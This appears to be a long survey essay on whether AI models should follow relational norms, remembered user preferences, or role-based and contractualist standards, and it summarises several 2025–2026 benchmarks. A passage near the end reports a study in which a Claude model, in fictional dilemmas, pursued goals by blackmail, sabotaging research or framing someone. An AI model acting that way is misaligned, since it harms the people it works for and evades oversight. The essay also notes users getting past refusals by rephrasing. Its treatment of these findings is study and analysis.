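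It is also unclear how accurate the predictions are. Four annotators judged 80 of the cases, and their answers correlated closely with the models' predictions. However, the annotators judged whether a case *should* be reported, while the models predicted whether someone *would* report it. People are probably more likely to answer yes to both questions when the crime is more severe, so the high correlation doesn't show that real people would report half of these crimes.

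The researchers counted moral words in the models' explanations to see which values the models appealed to. Loyalty words became more common as the relationship to the culprit became closer. Part of this increase is automatic, because "family" counts as a loyalty word, just as "theft" counts as a fairness word. A separate classifier that doesn't rely on counting words gave similar results, which makes the finding more credible.

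The gap between prediction and decision doesn't appear in every model either. The researchers also tested four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and training. Two judged reporting right in 77% and 84% of cases but chose to report in only 61% and 53%, and they predicted that hardly anyone would report. Another predicted that people would report in more cases than it judged reporting right. Size and training may therefore affect how a model treats loyalty. The researchers didn't test OLMo before this training, so they can't tell whether the training created the gap.

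Both 2026 tests treat a relationship as a degree of closeness, the measure that did poorly in the 2021 study. A parent, a sibling and a child all count as "family", and neither test varies who has authority over whom. The tests show whether models favour people who are close, but not whether models give more weight to disobedience at work and to coldness at home.

### Whether a model should copy human partiality

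*Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?* reviews research suggesting that people see failing to help family as gravely wrong, yet give more moral credit for helping strangers. This makes sense if family members owe each other help, since people get little praise for doing what they owe. On this view, partiality is partly a duty, not only a matter of valuing relatives more. A model that ignored it would give morally mistaken advice, such as telling someone to toss a coin when their mother and a stranger both need a lift to hospital.

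*Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* argues that a model that consistently plays down loyalty may be coherent but still favors some cultures' values over others. Many people in South and East Asia, for example, give more weight to duties that come with a role or relationship. Some philosophers would go further and align AI systems with the norms of social roles instead of anyone's preferences.

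The fact that people are partial doesn't show that they should be. Earp and colleagues stress that the Relational Norms model describes people's expectations without endorsing them. Loyalty to family and friends also leads to nepotism and cover-ups, and Sauter and Schirmer warn that steering language models towards human sensitivity could build in such biases. A court or benefits office needs to treat like cases alike. Partiality is also easy to exploit, because a user who wants help breaking a rule can claim that a brother's life depends on it, and the model usually can't check.

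Sauter and Schirmer consider three policies for a model faced with moral dilemmas: refuse to answer, apply the same rules however a case is described, or weigh the context as people do. They reject refusal, partly because users can get round it by rephrasing. Fixed rules are consistent but can miss differences that matter, such as whether an act is routine or an emergency. Weighing context as people do requires choosing which people the model should copy.

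An assistant has little reason to object when Ruth gives her mother a Saturday that she wouldn't give a colleague, because the burden falls mainly on Ruth. It has more reason to object when someone hides an assault that a friend committed, because this harms the victim, who has no say in the friendship. The 2026 tests mostly concern cases of this second type, involving killing, law-breaking and unreported crime. A model could reasonably be strict about them and still help users be good daughters and friends, so a high reporting rate in these tests doesn't show that a model would be tactless about Ruth's mother.

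This doesn't settle every case. If a mother asks for help getting her son a job at her company, the harm to other applicants is small and uncertain, and people differ on whether a recommendation is kindness or favouritism. An assistant can help her without being partial itself, by explaining what loyalty to her son seems to require and how it would harm the other applicants, then leaving the choice to her.

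### The same relationship in different cultures

Earp and colleagues expect the four functions to exist everywhere, because every society has to organise care, exchange, authority and sexual relationships. Societies differ in which relationships serve which functions, how strongly, and what counts as doing so. Neighbours in a Chinese farming village may look after one another without tracking who owes what, while neighbours in a city apartment block may owe each other little more than a fair exchange of favours.

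Earp and colleagues reported in 2021 that Hindu participants in Mysore, India, expected care from a wider range of people, including strangers, than participants in New Haven, in the United States, did. American wives thought a husband should care more for his wife than for his mother, while Egyptian wives thought the opposite. A model that had learned American norms could tell an Egyptian husband to put his wife first, as if that cultural preference applied everywhere.

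Norms also change over time. Doctors in many countries once expected patients to do as they were told and now more often share decisions with them. Training data that spans decades will include many examples of both norms.

As with values, setting norms country by country would miss differences within each country. Americans in the 2021 survey, for example, disagreed widely about some relationships. Norms for a type of relationship also miss what is particular to each relationship, which the *Value Faces* study tried to capture from people's messages. Someone who has moved from a village to a city may follow one norm with old neighbours and another with new ones, and a model can't infer which norm applies from the word "neighbour" in a prompt.

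## Assistants that must judge when a remembered preference applies

Many chatbots now store notes about their users and read them before replying. Suppose the notes say that a user likes jokes and emoji, and the user asks for a letter applying for a bank loan. A loan officer may not enjoy them, so the assistant has to work out from the recipient and the task whether the preference applies. This takes three skills:

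- Inferring a preference means working out from past conversations what the user wants and in which context.
- Applying it means following it where it fits.
- Withholding it means leaving it out where it doesn't fit, even though it is still true.

An assistant that follows every remembered preference in every context never misses one that applies, but it also follows those that don't. An assistant that ignores them all avoids that mistake but misses every preference that does apply. Methods that learn someone's preferences from past choices help an assistant infer what the person prefers, but it can still use a correctly inferred preference in a letter where it doesn't apply.

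### Preferences tied to people, activities and tools

A researcher polishing a paper with an assistant's help wants to stress classical methods when the co-author is Dr Chen, because the two have disagreed about this before. When the co-author is Dr Park, who favours computational methods, the researcher wants to stress those. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from cases like this. The researcher's preference is close to a relational one, but the type of relationship wouldn't reveal it, since both people are collaborators.

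Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated 252 fictional users, each with a list of people, places, tools and activities and a preference attached to each. It then simulated conversations in which the user asks for help, names the relevant person or thing, and complains about the replies until one satisfies the preference. The tested model reads eight of these conversations and a new request, then must identify which preference applies. In a third of the 756 conversation histories, an earlier conversation contains the opposite preference for a different person or thing. In another third, the user has changed their mind about the same person or thing.

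GPT-4o split each preference into separate points and compared the model's answer with the true preference. The best of ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, found 64.6% of the true points, and only 49.1% of the points it gave were correct. When it saw only the relevant conversations, these figures rose to 84.5% and 69.6%. When the preference was stated outright, seven of the ten models wrote replies that scored above 9 out of 10, so applying a known preference was fairly easy.

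The main difficulty was finding the right context. Kim and colleagues inspected 50 poor answers from each of two models. DeepSeek-R1 had taken a preference from the wrong context in 86% of its answers. Llama 3.1 405B did this in 40%, and in another 50% it just restated the request or common sense. Most models did best when the user had changed their mind, apparently because the models relied on the latest conversations. Such a model would write Ruth's mother a curt refusal if Ruth had last written to her manager.

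Real histories are probably harder than CUPID's, because every request in CUPID names the person or thing that matters, and only one matters at a time. The overall scores combine results for people, tools and places, so they don't show how well models handle relationships specifically.

### Jokes in a letter to the bank

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *BenchPreS*, supply the preferences and test whether models apply and withhold them correctly. Each of ten invented users has a memory of about 152 entries, five of which are preferences about writing: a role such as comedian, a format such as a school newsletter, a tone, a marker such as emoji or bold text, and a nickname. The assistant writes for each user to 39 recipients, each with a set task, which gives 10 × 39 × 5 = 1,950 decisions. Three of the researchers independently judged which preferences belonged in which messages. Two rates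 summarise the results:

misapplication rate = unsuitable preferences used / all unsuitable preferences

appropriate application rate = suitable preferences used / all suitable preferences

The table shows both rates under the ordinary prompt, and again with an added instruction to leave out preferences that don't suit the task.

| Model | Misapplied | Applied where suitable | Misapplied, with instruction | Applied where suitable, with instruction |
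|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 88.7% | 12.8% | 84.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 87.6% | 40.7% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 87.9% | 14.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 87.3% | 21.5% | 86.6% |

In one loan application, a model greeted the bank officer with "Hey there, Financial Wizard!" Models consistently struggled to withhold nicknames and markers such as emoji. All ten models could list every stored preference when asked, so forgetting did not cause such errors or missed preferences.

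Models that apply suitable preferences about equally often can differ greatly in how often they misapply preferences. Eight of the ten models that Yoon and colleagues tested applied between 81% and 89% of suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41% to 86% and didn't rise with the application rate. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, because those that apply more suitable preferences also misapply more, but that pattern depends on the two models that applied the fewest.

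The ordinary prompt also includes an instruction that memories "should be considered in how a response should be constructed". Gemini 3 Pro may have followed this literally, since adding one instruction removed most of its errors. Letting a model reason before answering raised both rates under the ordinary prompt. With the extra instruction, the reasoning version of one Qwen model did better on both rates than the non-reasoning version.

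### The missing former partner

Yoon and colleagues started with 49 pairs of recipient and task and dropped ten. They dropped one of these, negotiating shared responsibilities with a former partner, because the right answer may depend more on the relationship than on the task. They also kept only preferences on which all three annotators agreed, which removed another 5.7%. These exclusions give the benchmark clear right answers but remove most of what a test of relational preferences would need.

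The remaining recipients are officials and professionals, such as a court clerk, a landlord and a pharmacist. None are friends or relatives, and a supervisor and a team lead come closest to a personal relationship. Almost anyone would leave jokes out of a letter to a court, so a model can do well by knowing the etiquette of formal letters. It could even do well by following a blanket rule against humour and nicknames, though that rule would make its messages to friends stiff. BenchPreS therefore mainly tests whether a model adapts to situations where the right adaptation is the same for everyone.

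A joke to a former partner might ease the conversation or cause offence, depending on how the two get on. Outside annotators can't tell which, even if they agree with one another, because they don't know the two people. The same is true of Ruth's and Karim's messages to their mothers. A benchmark that included such cases would need labels from the people in the relationship, and the right answer would differ between users with identical notes.

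The 49 original pairs come from *CIMemories* (Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2025), which does include a close friend. The benchmark covers facts that an assistant might disclose about a user, such as a diagnosis or a salary. To label which facts each recipient should get, the researchers had GPT-5 play three people with different attitudes to privacy, and they used only the cases where all three agreed. When GPT-5 wrote to the close friend about recent changes in the user's life, it included 11% of the facts about relationships labelled necessary and leaked a third of the facts about work labelled inappropriate. These results are hard to interpret, because people tell different friends different things and the labels don't reflect any particular friendship.

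Overall, GPT-5 leaked 25.1% of the facts that it should sometimes have withheld, and Qwen-3 32B leaked 69.1%. These figures are much less alarming than they look, because a fact counts as leaked if it appears in any of the five drafts of any unsuitable message. If each draft had a 1% chance of leaking a given fact, the chance of at least one leak across 40 such messages (200 drafts) would be 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that many of the released labels are blank, which has made the data hard for other researchers to reuse.

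*CIDER* (2026), a dataset about privacy preferences, separates recipients into close contacts, professional contacts and the public, on the grounds that people's willingness to share information depends on who will receive it. A benchmark for stored preferences could do the same, though "close contacts" would still group Ruth's mother with her friends.

### Choosing a suitable reply and writing one

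*PairPref* contains 1,227 pairs in which the preference and the request stay the same and only the situation changes. In one pair, a user who likes food so hot that it numbs the mouth asks what to order. The assistant should apply the preference if the user is eating alone, but set it aside if the user is sharing a bowl with someone who has been hiccuping since trying the table sauce.

The researchers gave eight models two tests. In one, the model picked from four ready-made replies and succeeded if it picked a suitable one in both situations of a pair. Random guessing would succeed on 12.5% of pairs. In the other, the model wrote its own replies, and another model judged them. The table shows five of the eight models.

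| Model | Picks suitably in both situations | Writes suitably in both | Uses the preference in both written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 9.3% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 10.6% | 83.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 17.9% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 18.3% | 75.1% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 3.6% | 92.0% |

The two success rates follow different rules, so they can't be compared directly. But even on pairs where a model had picked suitably, it used the preference in both of its own replies 72% to 92% of the time. A stricter prompt helped less than in BenchPreS. It raised GPT-6 Astra's success at writing from 17.9% to 26.8% and made little difference to most other models tested.

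Some of the failures are debatable. In one case, a user drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and has just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 advised skipping the urn, spending the credit on food and walking to a better coffee shop. The judge marked this as a failure, but such a user might well agree with the advice.

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) investigates why models follow remembered preferences in their replies even when they can correctly label those preferences as ones to suppress. When Gemma-4-31B only had to label BenchPreS preferences as "apply" or "suppress", it correctly labelled 99% of those it should suppress. When it wrote the messages, those same preferences scored 9.44 out of 10 for how strongly they showed in the text.

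The researchers then had models label the preferences and write the message in one go. Most of the errors were in the labels, which the message then followed. For Ministral-3-8B, the share of unsuitable preferences labelled correctly fell from 84% to 19%. To measure this shift, Jang and colleagues used the score

s = log P(apply) − log P(suppress)

They found that just telling the model it will have to write an answer raises s for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. If s rises from −1 to 1, for example, the chance of "apply" rises from 27% to 73%. The model can still tell the two kinds of preference apart about as well as before, but it is more likely to apply both. Subtracting a constant from s reduced the leakage while mostly preserving the suitable preferences.

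Writing the labels first also helped, cutting Gemma's leakage score on BenchPreS from 9.44 to 1.83, although its score for following suitable preferences fell from 8.23 to 6.81. A larger reasoning budget made almost no difference to leakage in the one model tested for it. This fits the pattern in PairPref, although Jang and colleagues didn't test the same models.

### When the request conflicts with the profile

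Assistants can more easily avoid applying a remembered preference when the request itself rules it out. In *Beyond Preference Following*, Ji, Sun and Lu (2026) introduced PCA-Bench, which pairs each of 64 rewriting tasks with four preferences: one that is compatible with the request, one that competes with a goal of the request, one that contradicts a firm requirement, and one that is irrelevant. They tested three models with three versions of each user profile, for 576 replies per type of preference.

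When the preference contradicted a requirement, 524 replies (91%) followed the request. Only 21 followed the preference and failed the task, and 19 of these came from DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. In one of its replies, the model turned quotations into indirect speech although the request called for exact quotes. When the preference was irrelevant, the judge confirmed no case of it affecting a reply, but left about a tenth of the replies undecided.

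This is far better than the results in BenchPreS, where models had to infer the standard from the recipient. Ruth may therefore get what she wants if she asks for a long, warm refusal, but not if she only mentions that the message is for her mother. The comparison is rough because the models differ. The preferences in PCA-Bench also come with a stated scope, such as "for room relocation notices", so the model has much less to judge.

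The models had more trouble when a preference competed with a goal, such as when a notice about a room change should ideally open with the new room and time but the user likes to give the reason first. They met the requirements and followed the preference in 70.5% of these cases, against 89.1% for compatible preferences. Gemini-3.5-Flash did so most often (76.6%). But in cases where all three models succeeded, its replies lost the most quality compared with replies written without a profile (0.46 points on a five-point scale, against 0.28 and 0.29 for the other two). Measuring only how often each model followed preferences would have ranked it first and missed this loss.

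### Profiles that don't reveal the preference

Sometimes the user has never stated the preference the assistant needs. For *VIBE-BENCH*, Jiang, Deng and colleagues (2026) invented 3,504 users whose conversations about work and hobbies hint at their personalities. When a user describes something upsetting, the model should suggest a way of coping that, according to published psychological research, suits that user's personality.

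On average, six models chose a suitable coping strategy 21.5% of the time with no history, 18.4% with the full history and 24.2% with a summary of it. Fine-tuning on the training examples gave 18.0%, although it made the replies more like the reference answers. When the history stated the preference outright, a fine-tuned model reached 100%. The models could follow a stated preference but hadn't learned the link between personality and coping strategy. Including worked explanations of this link in the training data raised accuracy by 44 points.

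It isn't clear that an assistant should be good at this kind of inference. The right answers come from average tendencies, and Jiang and colleagues warn that overusing these leads to stereotyping and that the tendencies should never override what a user says directly. Asking an upset user what would help may be kinder and more accurate than inferring a coping strategy from how they talk about sport.

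### Whether stronger models do better

Stronger models are better at inferring preferences than at withholding them. In CUPID, larger models and reasoning models generally did better. In BenchPreS, GPT-5.2 misapplied fewer than half as many preferences as Gemini 3 Pro, though both were leading models. Of the eight models in PairPref, Claude Opus 5 ranked first at picking replies but sixth at writing them, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first at writing. No benchmark here followed several generations of models from one developer, so it is hard to say whether the problem is shrinking, but the PairPref results show that it was still common in models from 2026.

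All these users are synthetic, and in most of the benchmarks someone other than the user decides when the preference applies. CUPID's simulated users react to each reply, but the same model wrote both the users and their reactions. A real user might enjoy the joke in the loan letter or be annoyed by it, and might not know which until they read the draft. Invented preferences are also tidy, which probably makes inferring them look easier than inferring real ones.

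Errors by the judges matter most when misapplication is rare. In BenchPreS, the judging model disagreed with a human on 11.3% of a sample. If it were wrong that often both when a preference was misapplied and when it wasn't, a model that never misapplied a preference would still get a misapplication rate of 11.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 12.8% with the extra instruction could therefore mean that it almost never misapplied preferences, but its original rate of 86.5% would still indicate frequent misapplication.

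The evidence for the judge in PairPref is weaker because no human checked its verdicts on written replies. Two people did check 200 of the pairs, after the researchers had revised more than half of them. Both agreed with the original labels in 90% of pairs, but in 8% they thought the preference applied in the opposite situation. These errors are too few to explain success rates below 20%, but a lenient or strict judge could change those rates considerably.

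Developers could avoid some of these judgements by having the assistant limit a preference's scope when storing it. *What a Memory Preview Cannot Tell You* (2026) describes rules under which a one-off choice never becomes a lasting preference, a stated preference applies only to its original task, and nothing carries over to another person. If Ruth had asked for short refusals to her manager, the assistant would not apply that preference to messages to her mother. But Ruth would have to state her preference again for each new task, including many where she would have been happy for the assistant to guess.

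## Following the norms of a role or situation instead of anyone's preferences

Suppose Karim asks an AI assistant for a blunt two-line message to his mother, and most people who know them both would think it unkind. An assistant that has learned his preferences in context will write it. Some philosophers and AI researchers agree that the right response depends on context but deny that anyone's preferences should determine it. They want AI systems to follow standards for their role, the norms of the setting, or terms that the people affected would accept.

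### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the idea that alignment means satisfying one person's preferences or the combined preferences of many. It argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to someone. Preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, and the preferences alone don't determine which ones an assistant should follow. Some, such as an angry person's wish to hurt someone, deserve no help.

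They propose that each system should meet the standards of its social role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. In their sketch, a good assistant doesn't assume that a preference from one context holds in another. When someone faces options that are hard to compare, it helps them understand the options without claiming to know which is best. It recognises that a person's values can matter more than a passing request, and it may refuse to harm others on the person's behalf.

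Ruth and Karim need different drafts, and an assistant can't work out the difference from a general standard for assistants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences, but in their view its role determines how it uses them. A good assistant might write Karim's two lines and mention that his mother could find them cold.

The proposal is closer to current training than it sounds. Annotators usually judge which reply is more helpful or less harmful, not which they would personally enjoy, so a reward model may already learn a rough standard for how assistants should behave. That would help explain why, in tests on real users, preferences shared by everyone predicted choices about as well as personal ones did, though a common taste for well-written answers would also explain it.

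Developers would ask a different question and put it to different people. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, but they might object once they considered the law and the writers, and copyright holders might deserve a veto. To judge harm, developers could select annotators from the people a harmful reply would affect most.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards. This is a form of contractualism, the view that the right rules are those people could agree to under fair conditions. They expect people with different values to agree on limits for one kind of system more easily than on a single scale for ranking all outcomes. If actual agreement isn't possible, developers can estimate what people would agree to. If a system barely affects outsiders, each group can run its own. A religious community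 and its secular neighbours could do this until one group's system harmed the other. Agreement would be hardest to reach at that point.

The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. It counts moral graphs and training on written principles as early steps. Learning norms wouldn't by itself keep a model up to date. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that the training signal stays fixed once developers have collected the data, and this applies to judgements about norms as much as to preferences.

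### Appropriateness without shared values

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, doubt that a society has a hidden common goal that better reasoning would reveal. They think that people keep disagreeing, and that a group stays stable because it has ways to prevent and settle conflicts, including a collective sense of what is appropriate.

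They define norms in terms of conventions and sanctions. A convention is a pattern that people repeat because of precedent. A sanction is anything people say or do that conveys approval or disapproval. A behaviour is a norm when a widespread convention of sanctioning encourages it. If office workers generally turn cold towards anyone who refuses a request without a reason, then giving a reason is a norm, whatever each of them privately prefers. People can state some norms as rules, but they can only recognise others, such as how close to stand to someone.

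No one person can change the norms between strangers. Among family and friends, what is appropriate depends on the history of the relationship, and one person can change it, as when friends start taking turns paying for dinner. Under the theory, the appropriate message for Ruth's mother can therefore be the opposite of the one for Karim's mother, though an assistant would still have to know the history of each relationship.

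Leibo and colleagues model human decisions as pattern completion, much like a language model continuing a text. They infer that language models have learned many norms from human writing. AI safety researchers once worried that a cleaning robot would throw away a phone along with the sweet wrappers because its designer had not specified the difference in its reward function. A language model can tell which of these to throw away, and is more likely to fail by losing track of its role. The tests of remembered preferences support this, since models that could recognise an unsuitable preference often still used it in the message.

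*Societal and technological progress*, a 2025 follow-up by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, rejects the "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. Moral graphs depend on a modest version of that assumption. The paper compares society to a patchwork quilt, in which communities keep their own norms and are stitched together by courts, legislatures and habits of compromise. On this view, an AI system fails when it breaks the norms of the community it is working in.

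Following norms is hardest when communities disagree, because an instruction to behave appropriately doesn't settle whose norms count. A baker who refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding follows one community's norms and violates another's. Leibo and colleagues would leave such conflicts to institutions, but if the baker asks an assistant to write the refusal, the assistant has to act before any court rules.

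Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions can also keep bad behaviour in place. They deny that "anything goes", because diverse societies rely on shared procedures and on condemning extreme acts such as war crimes. They defend these limits as practical conditions for living together, not as timeless truths. So far they offer a theory of appropriateness but no model trained to follow it.

### Simulating an agreement

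Contractualists need a way to work out what people would agree to when those people can't meet to negotiate. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* that an AI system should approximate the agreement, with more or less effort depending on the case. The ideal is a negotiation among everyone affected, with full information and unlimited time. A system can approximate this by simulating the negotiation, by asking what would happen if everyone acted the same way, or, with the least effort, by applying a rule that came out of earlier agreements.

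One way to score an agreement is to multiply together what each party gains compared with no cooperation. Suppose Ruth's mother asks for Ruth's time on Saturday. If Ruth gives the whole day, her mother gains 9 and Ruth gains 1, so the product is 9. If Ruth gives only the morning, her mother gains 5 and Ruth gains 4, so the product is 20. The morning scores higher even though the total gain is lower, because the product favours gains that are shared more evenly.

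The system then chooses the method m with the highest expected value of

(gain to party 1 × gain to party 2 × …) − cost of using m

Suppose applying the rule "help your parents when they ask" takes 1 unit of effort and leads to helping for the whole day, for a net value of 8. Simulating the negotiation takes 5 units but leads to helping for the morning, for a net value of 15, so the extra thought is worthwhile.

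The subtraction is a problem because gains have no natural unit. If we divide Ruth's numbers by three, the morning still has the larger product, but the rule now has a net value of 2 and the simulation about 1.7, so the system would stop at the rule and give up the whole Saturday. Changing the units therefore has the same effect as lowering the stakes. Levine and colleagues present the formula as one possible version, and they would need a common scale for gains and costs to use it.

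Their experiment tested prompts instead of the formula. They wrote 240 cases about AI agents, with help from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a project assistant needs a work email from the private archive of Chloe, a colleague who can't be reached. Retrieving it would save a launch that brings the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and gives Chloe two years of job security. The researchers set the correct answer as "yes" in the half of the cases where, as in this one, breaking a rule benefits everyone, and "no" in the half where breaking it helps little and does more harm.

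Four models answered under different prompts. When told to apply simple rules, they did well on the second half and badly on the first. When told to simulate a negotiation, they were nearly perfect on both halves but produced the most text. When told to choose between the two methods, their effort and accuracy were between those of the other two prompts, and this prompt seemed to help the smallest model, OpenAI's o4-mini, the most.

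These results show that models can carry out the reasoning, but give little evidence about whether it gives morally right answers. In the negotiation prompt, the researchers told models to treat whatever the bargainers would agree to as the moral answer and to ignore other ideas about rights, and they had set the correct answers by the same standard. The cases also leave out the disagreement that contractualism is meant to handle, because all parties stand to gain in every "yes" case.

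Predicting that someone would consent is also not the same as getting their consent. In one of the cases used to develop the prompts, a stranger offers Hank $1 million to replace a flower in his absent neighbour's garden with a plastic one. The neighbour would probably agree in return for a share of the money. But Hank can keep all of it, in which case the neighbour loses a flower without having agreed or been paid.

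### Whether preferences can represent an obligation

Pasandi and Pasandi (2026) write in *Alignment Is Not Enough* that preference optimisation "cannot represent relational ethics at all, because relational obligations are not preferences". They argue that a preference is something a user would choose if asked, whereas the design of a companion chatbot can create obligations that nobody chose. Training also compares single replies, while emotional dependence builds up over months.

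They are right that an obligation isn't a preference. A company can owe its users warning of a change that none of them has thought about. But preference data can still represent an obligation. Let h be the whole history of someone's dealings with a chatbot, and score it by

R(h) = u(h) − 100 · v(h)

where u is the user's enjoyment, from 0 to 10, and v is the number of times the chatbot breached an obligation. Every history without a breach then outranks every history with one. If annotators compared histories by this standard, an ordinary reward model could learn it from their choices.

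Comparisons of isolated replies miss patterns across conversations. "Stay a little longer" may be harmless once but manipulative if repeated every night, and a reward model can distinguish these cases only if it is also given the earlier conversations. This is difficult in practice because few annotators will read six months of someone's chats, and some harms appear only later.

A score also leaves out who is owed the duty and who can waive it. Ruth's mother can release her from a promise to help with the move, but Ruth's manager can't. A reward model could fit every recorded case without learning this, then misjudge a new one.

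The most persuasive examples in Pasandi and Pasandi concern duties that no reply could fulfil, however well it scored. Their sample assessment of Replika, the AI companion, would have required the company to warn and support users before changing the companion's personality. That duty falls on the company because it makes the change. They cite a working paper in which the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose from 0.13% to 0.65% after the 2023 update. The assessment is only an illustration, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated a way to measure how deep a user's bond with an AI companion is.

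*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) finds a legal model for such duties in relationships where one party exercises judgement over another's central interests. Some of these duties begin with a formal status, such as trustee. Others depend on how the relationship develops, and these would suit a chatbot that someone gradually comes to rely on. Unlike a doctor or teacher, the developer designs the terms of the relationship and can change them on its own.

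Users' rankings are a poor guide to relational obligations. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through interaction, so a system can satisfy its users by shaping what they want. Preferences can therefore represent these obligations only if the people doing the ranking already judge by the obligation instead of by what the user wants.

### A floor beneath local norms

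An assistant that follows norms instead of preferences may learn bad norms. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) cites a UNICEF estimate that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 worldwide experience violent discipline in a given month. About 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly, and in some countries a majority do. A parenting assistant that followed local norms could recommend physical punishment.

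Their deeper worry is that norms and institutions sustain each other. Where officials expect bribes, paying one can be sensible for each person, even if everyone would prefer an honest system. An assistant that drafts a tactful letter and suggests how much to pay makes bribery easier and gives it the appearance of authority. Because it does this for everyone who asks, it can entrench a norm that its users would like to escape.

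Kazeev and Phan therefore want limits that no local norm can override. The system should solve the user's problem as competently as possible while remaining factually accurate, honest and lawful. These limits are fixed constraints, because a system that weighed honesty against results would learn to tell useful lies. It might, for example, exaggerate a treatment's benefits so that patients keep taking it. The system can draft a persuasive sales pitch but not a fake testimonial. By the same reasoning, it could presumably help Ruth refuse her mother tactfully but not invent a prior engagement, even if everyone in the family considers such excuses good manners.

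Above the floor, they think assistants should adapt a great deal, including in their language, formality and assumptions about local law. Advice should also vary where neither side of a disagreement is plainly correct, such as how far to rely on family in old age. They respond to the objection that the floor is itself a product of Western culture by arguing that each part is judged by something other than popularity: accuracy by whether claims match reality, competence by outcomes, honesty by whether the system's statements match what it represents as true, and lawfulness by whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

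That reply works better for accuracy than for the harms the floor is meant to prevent. Hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions, and an assistant could help a parent do it without lying or breaking the law. Kazeev and Phan could say that such advice is incompetent because it harms children, but they also let the user's goal determine which outcome counts. Consensual same-sex activity is a crime in 67 countries. Kazeev and Phan avoid siding with those laws by defining lawfulness as impartial, predictable rules instead of obedience to every statute, but an impartially enforced ban would still meet that definition. To exclude these harms, the floor would need a commitment to people's rights, which is much harder to tie to an outside benchmark.

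Some of their survey evidence also measures what people think is common, not what they value. About nine in ten respondents in Iraq, Jordan, Lebanon and Egypt said that people commonly get jobs through *wasta*, or personal connections, but many of those respondents may hate the practice.

They argue, against Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, that a negotiation among people with harmful values could end up endorsing those values. The contractualist can answer that standards must be ones nobody could reasonably reject, and that a beaten child has good reason to reject a norm of beating. But this protects the child only if the negotiators accept that condition before they start. Contractualism therefore has its own floor of rules about fair agreement, and the dispute is partly about what the floor should include.

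### Fixed principles, read with judgement

Defenders of written principles can accept most of what these critics say about context. A principle such as "be considerate" calls for a short message to one mother and a long one to another, with no change in wording. Levine and colleagues use a similar example to support their own view. A sign that reads "emergency vehicles only" should let through an ordinary car carrying a doctor to the emergency, but perhaps not an ambulance whose driver is visiting a friend. A reader who understands the sign's purpose can handle both cases without a new sign for each. On this view, OpenAI's Model Spec and similar documents can stay fixed while the behaviour adapts, provided models learn the reasons behind the wording.

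Anthropic has tested whether teaching reasons helps. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained the company's model Claude Sonnet 4 on different kinds of examples. They then measured how often, in fictional dilemmas, it pursued a goal by blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Unethical actions |
|---|---|---|
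| None added | – | 22% |
| Claude behaves well in dilemmas like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Claude advises users on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

In the advice examples, the user faced the dilemma and Claude only gave advice. Training on them still matched the best result with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and the resulting model also did best overall on a separate, broader audit of misbehaviour. Before training, Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and act. Without this rewriting, the rate of unethical actions was 19%.

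In other experiments, Kutasov and colleagues trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. When they applied further reinforcement learning to models trained on constitutional documents, the improvement lasted.

The evidence that reasons help is good but less direct than the title suggests. The fall from 15% to 3% comes from adding reasoning to similar dilemmas. The broader audit compared the advice with the test-like dilemmas, which apparently also contained ethical reasoning, so the advantage there may come from the variety or quality of the advice.

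The researchers also tried selecting examples with the reward model from Claude's ordinary training, but this worked even worse than the selection that gave 15%. They think the reward model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such dilemmas. This result favours the critics of preferences, because Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had warned that scores learned in one context are unlikely to carry over to another.

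However, the experiments do little to settle the dispute between fixed principles and local norms. Almost everyone agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail an engineer, so the tests don't show how a model would apply its principles where reasonable people or cultures differ. Anthropic also wrote the constitution, trained the models and designed the tests.

Developers who teach a model reasons also have to choose which reasons to teach. The instructions that produced the best test-like examples told Claude to oppose unfair rules openly but leave the final decision to humans. A model trained that way would probably refuse to open Chloe's archive, although Levine and colleagues count "yes" as the correct answer. A model that refused and a model that agreed could both explain their choice well.

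The experiments also did not vary the relationship while keeping the task the same. A closer test would train one model on the reasons behind a set of principles and another on people's past choices, then have both write refusals from those people to their managers and mothers. The senders and recipients could then judge the messages.

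## How to measure whether a model captures disagreement among groups

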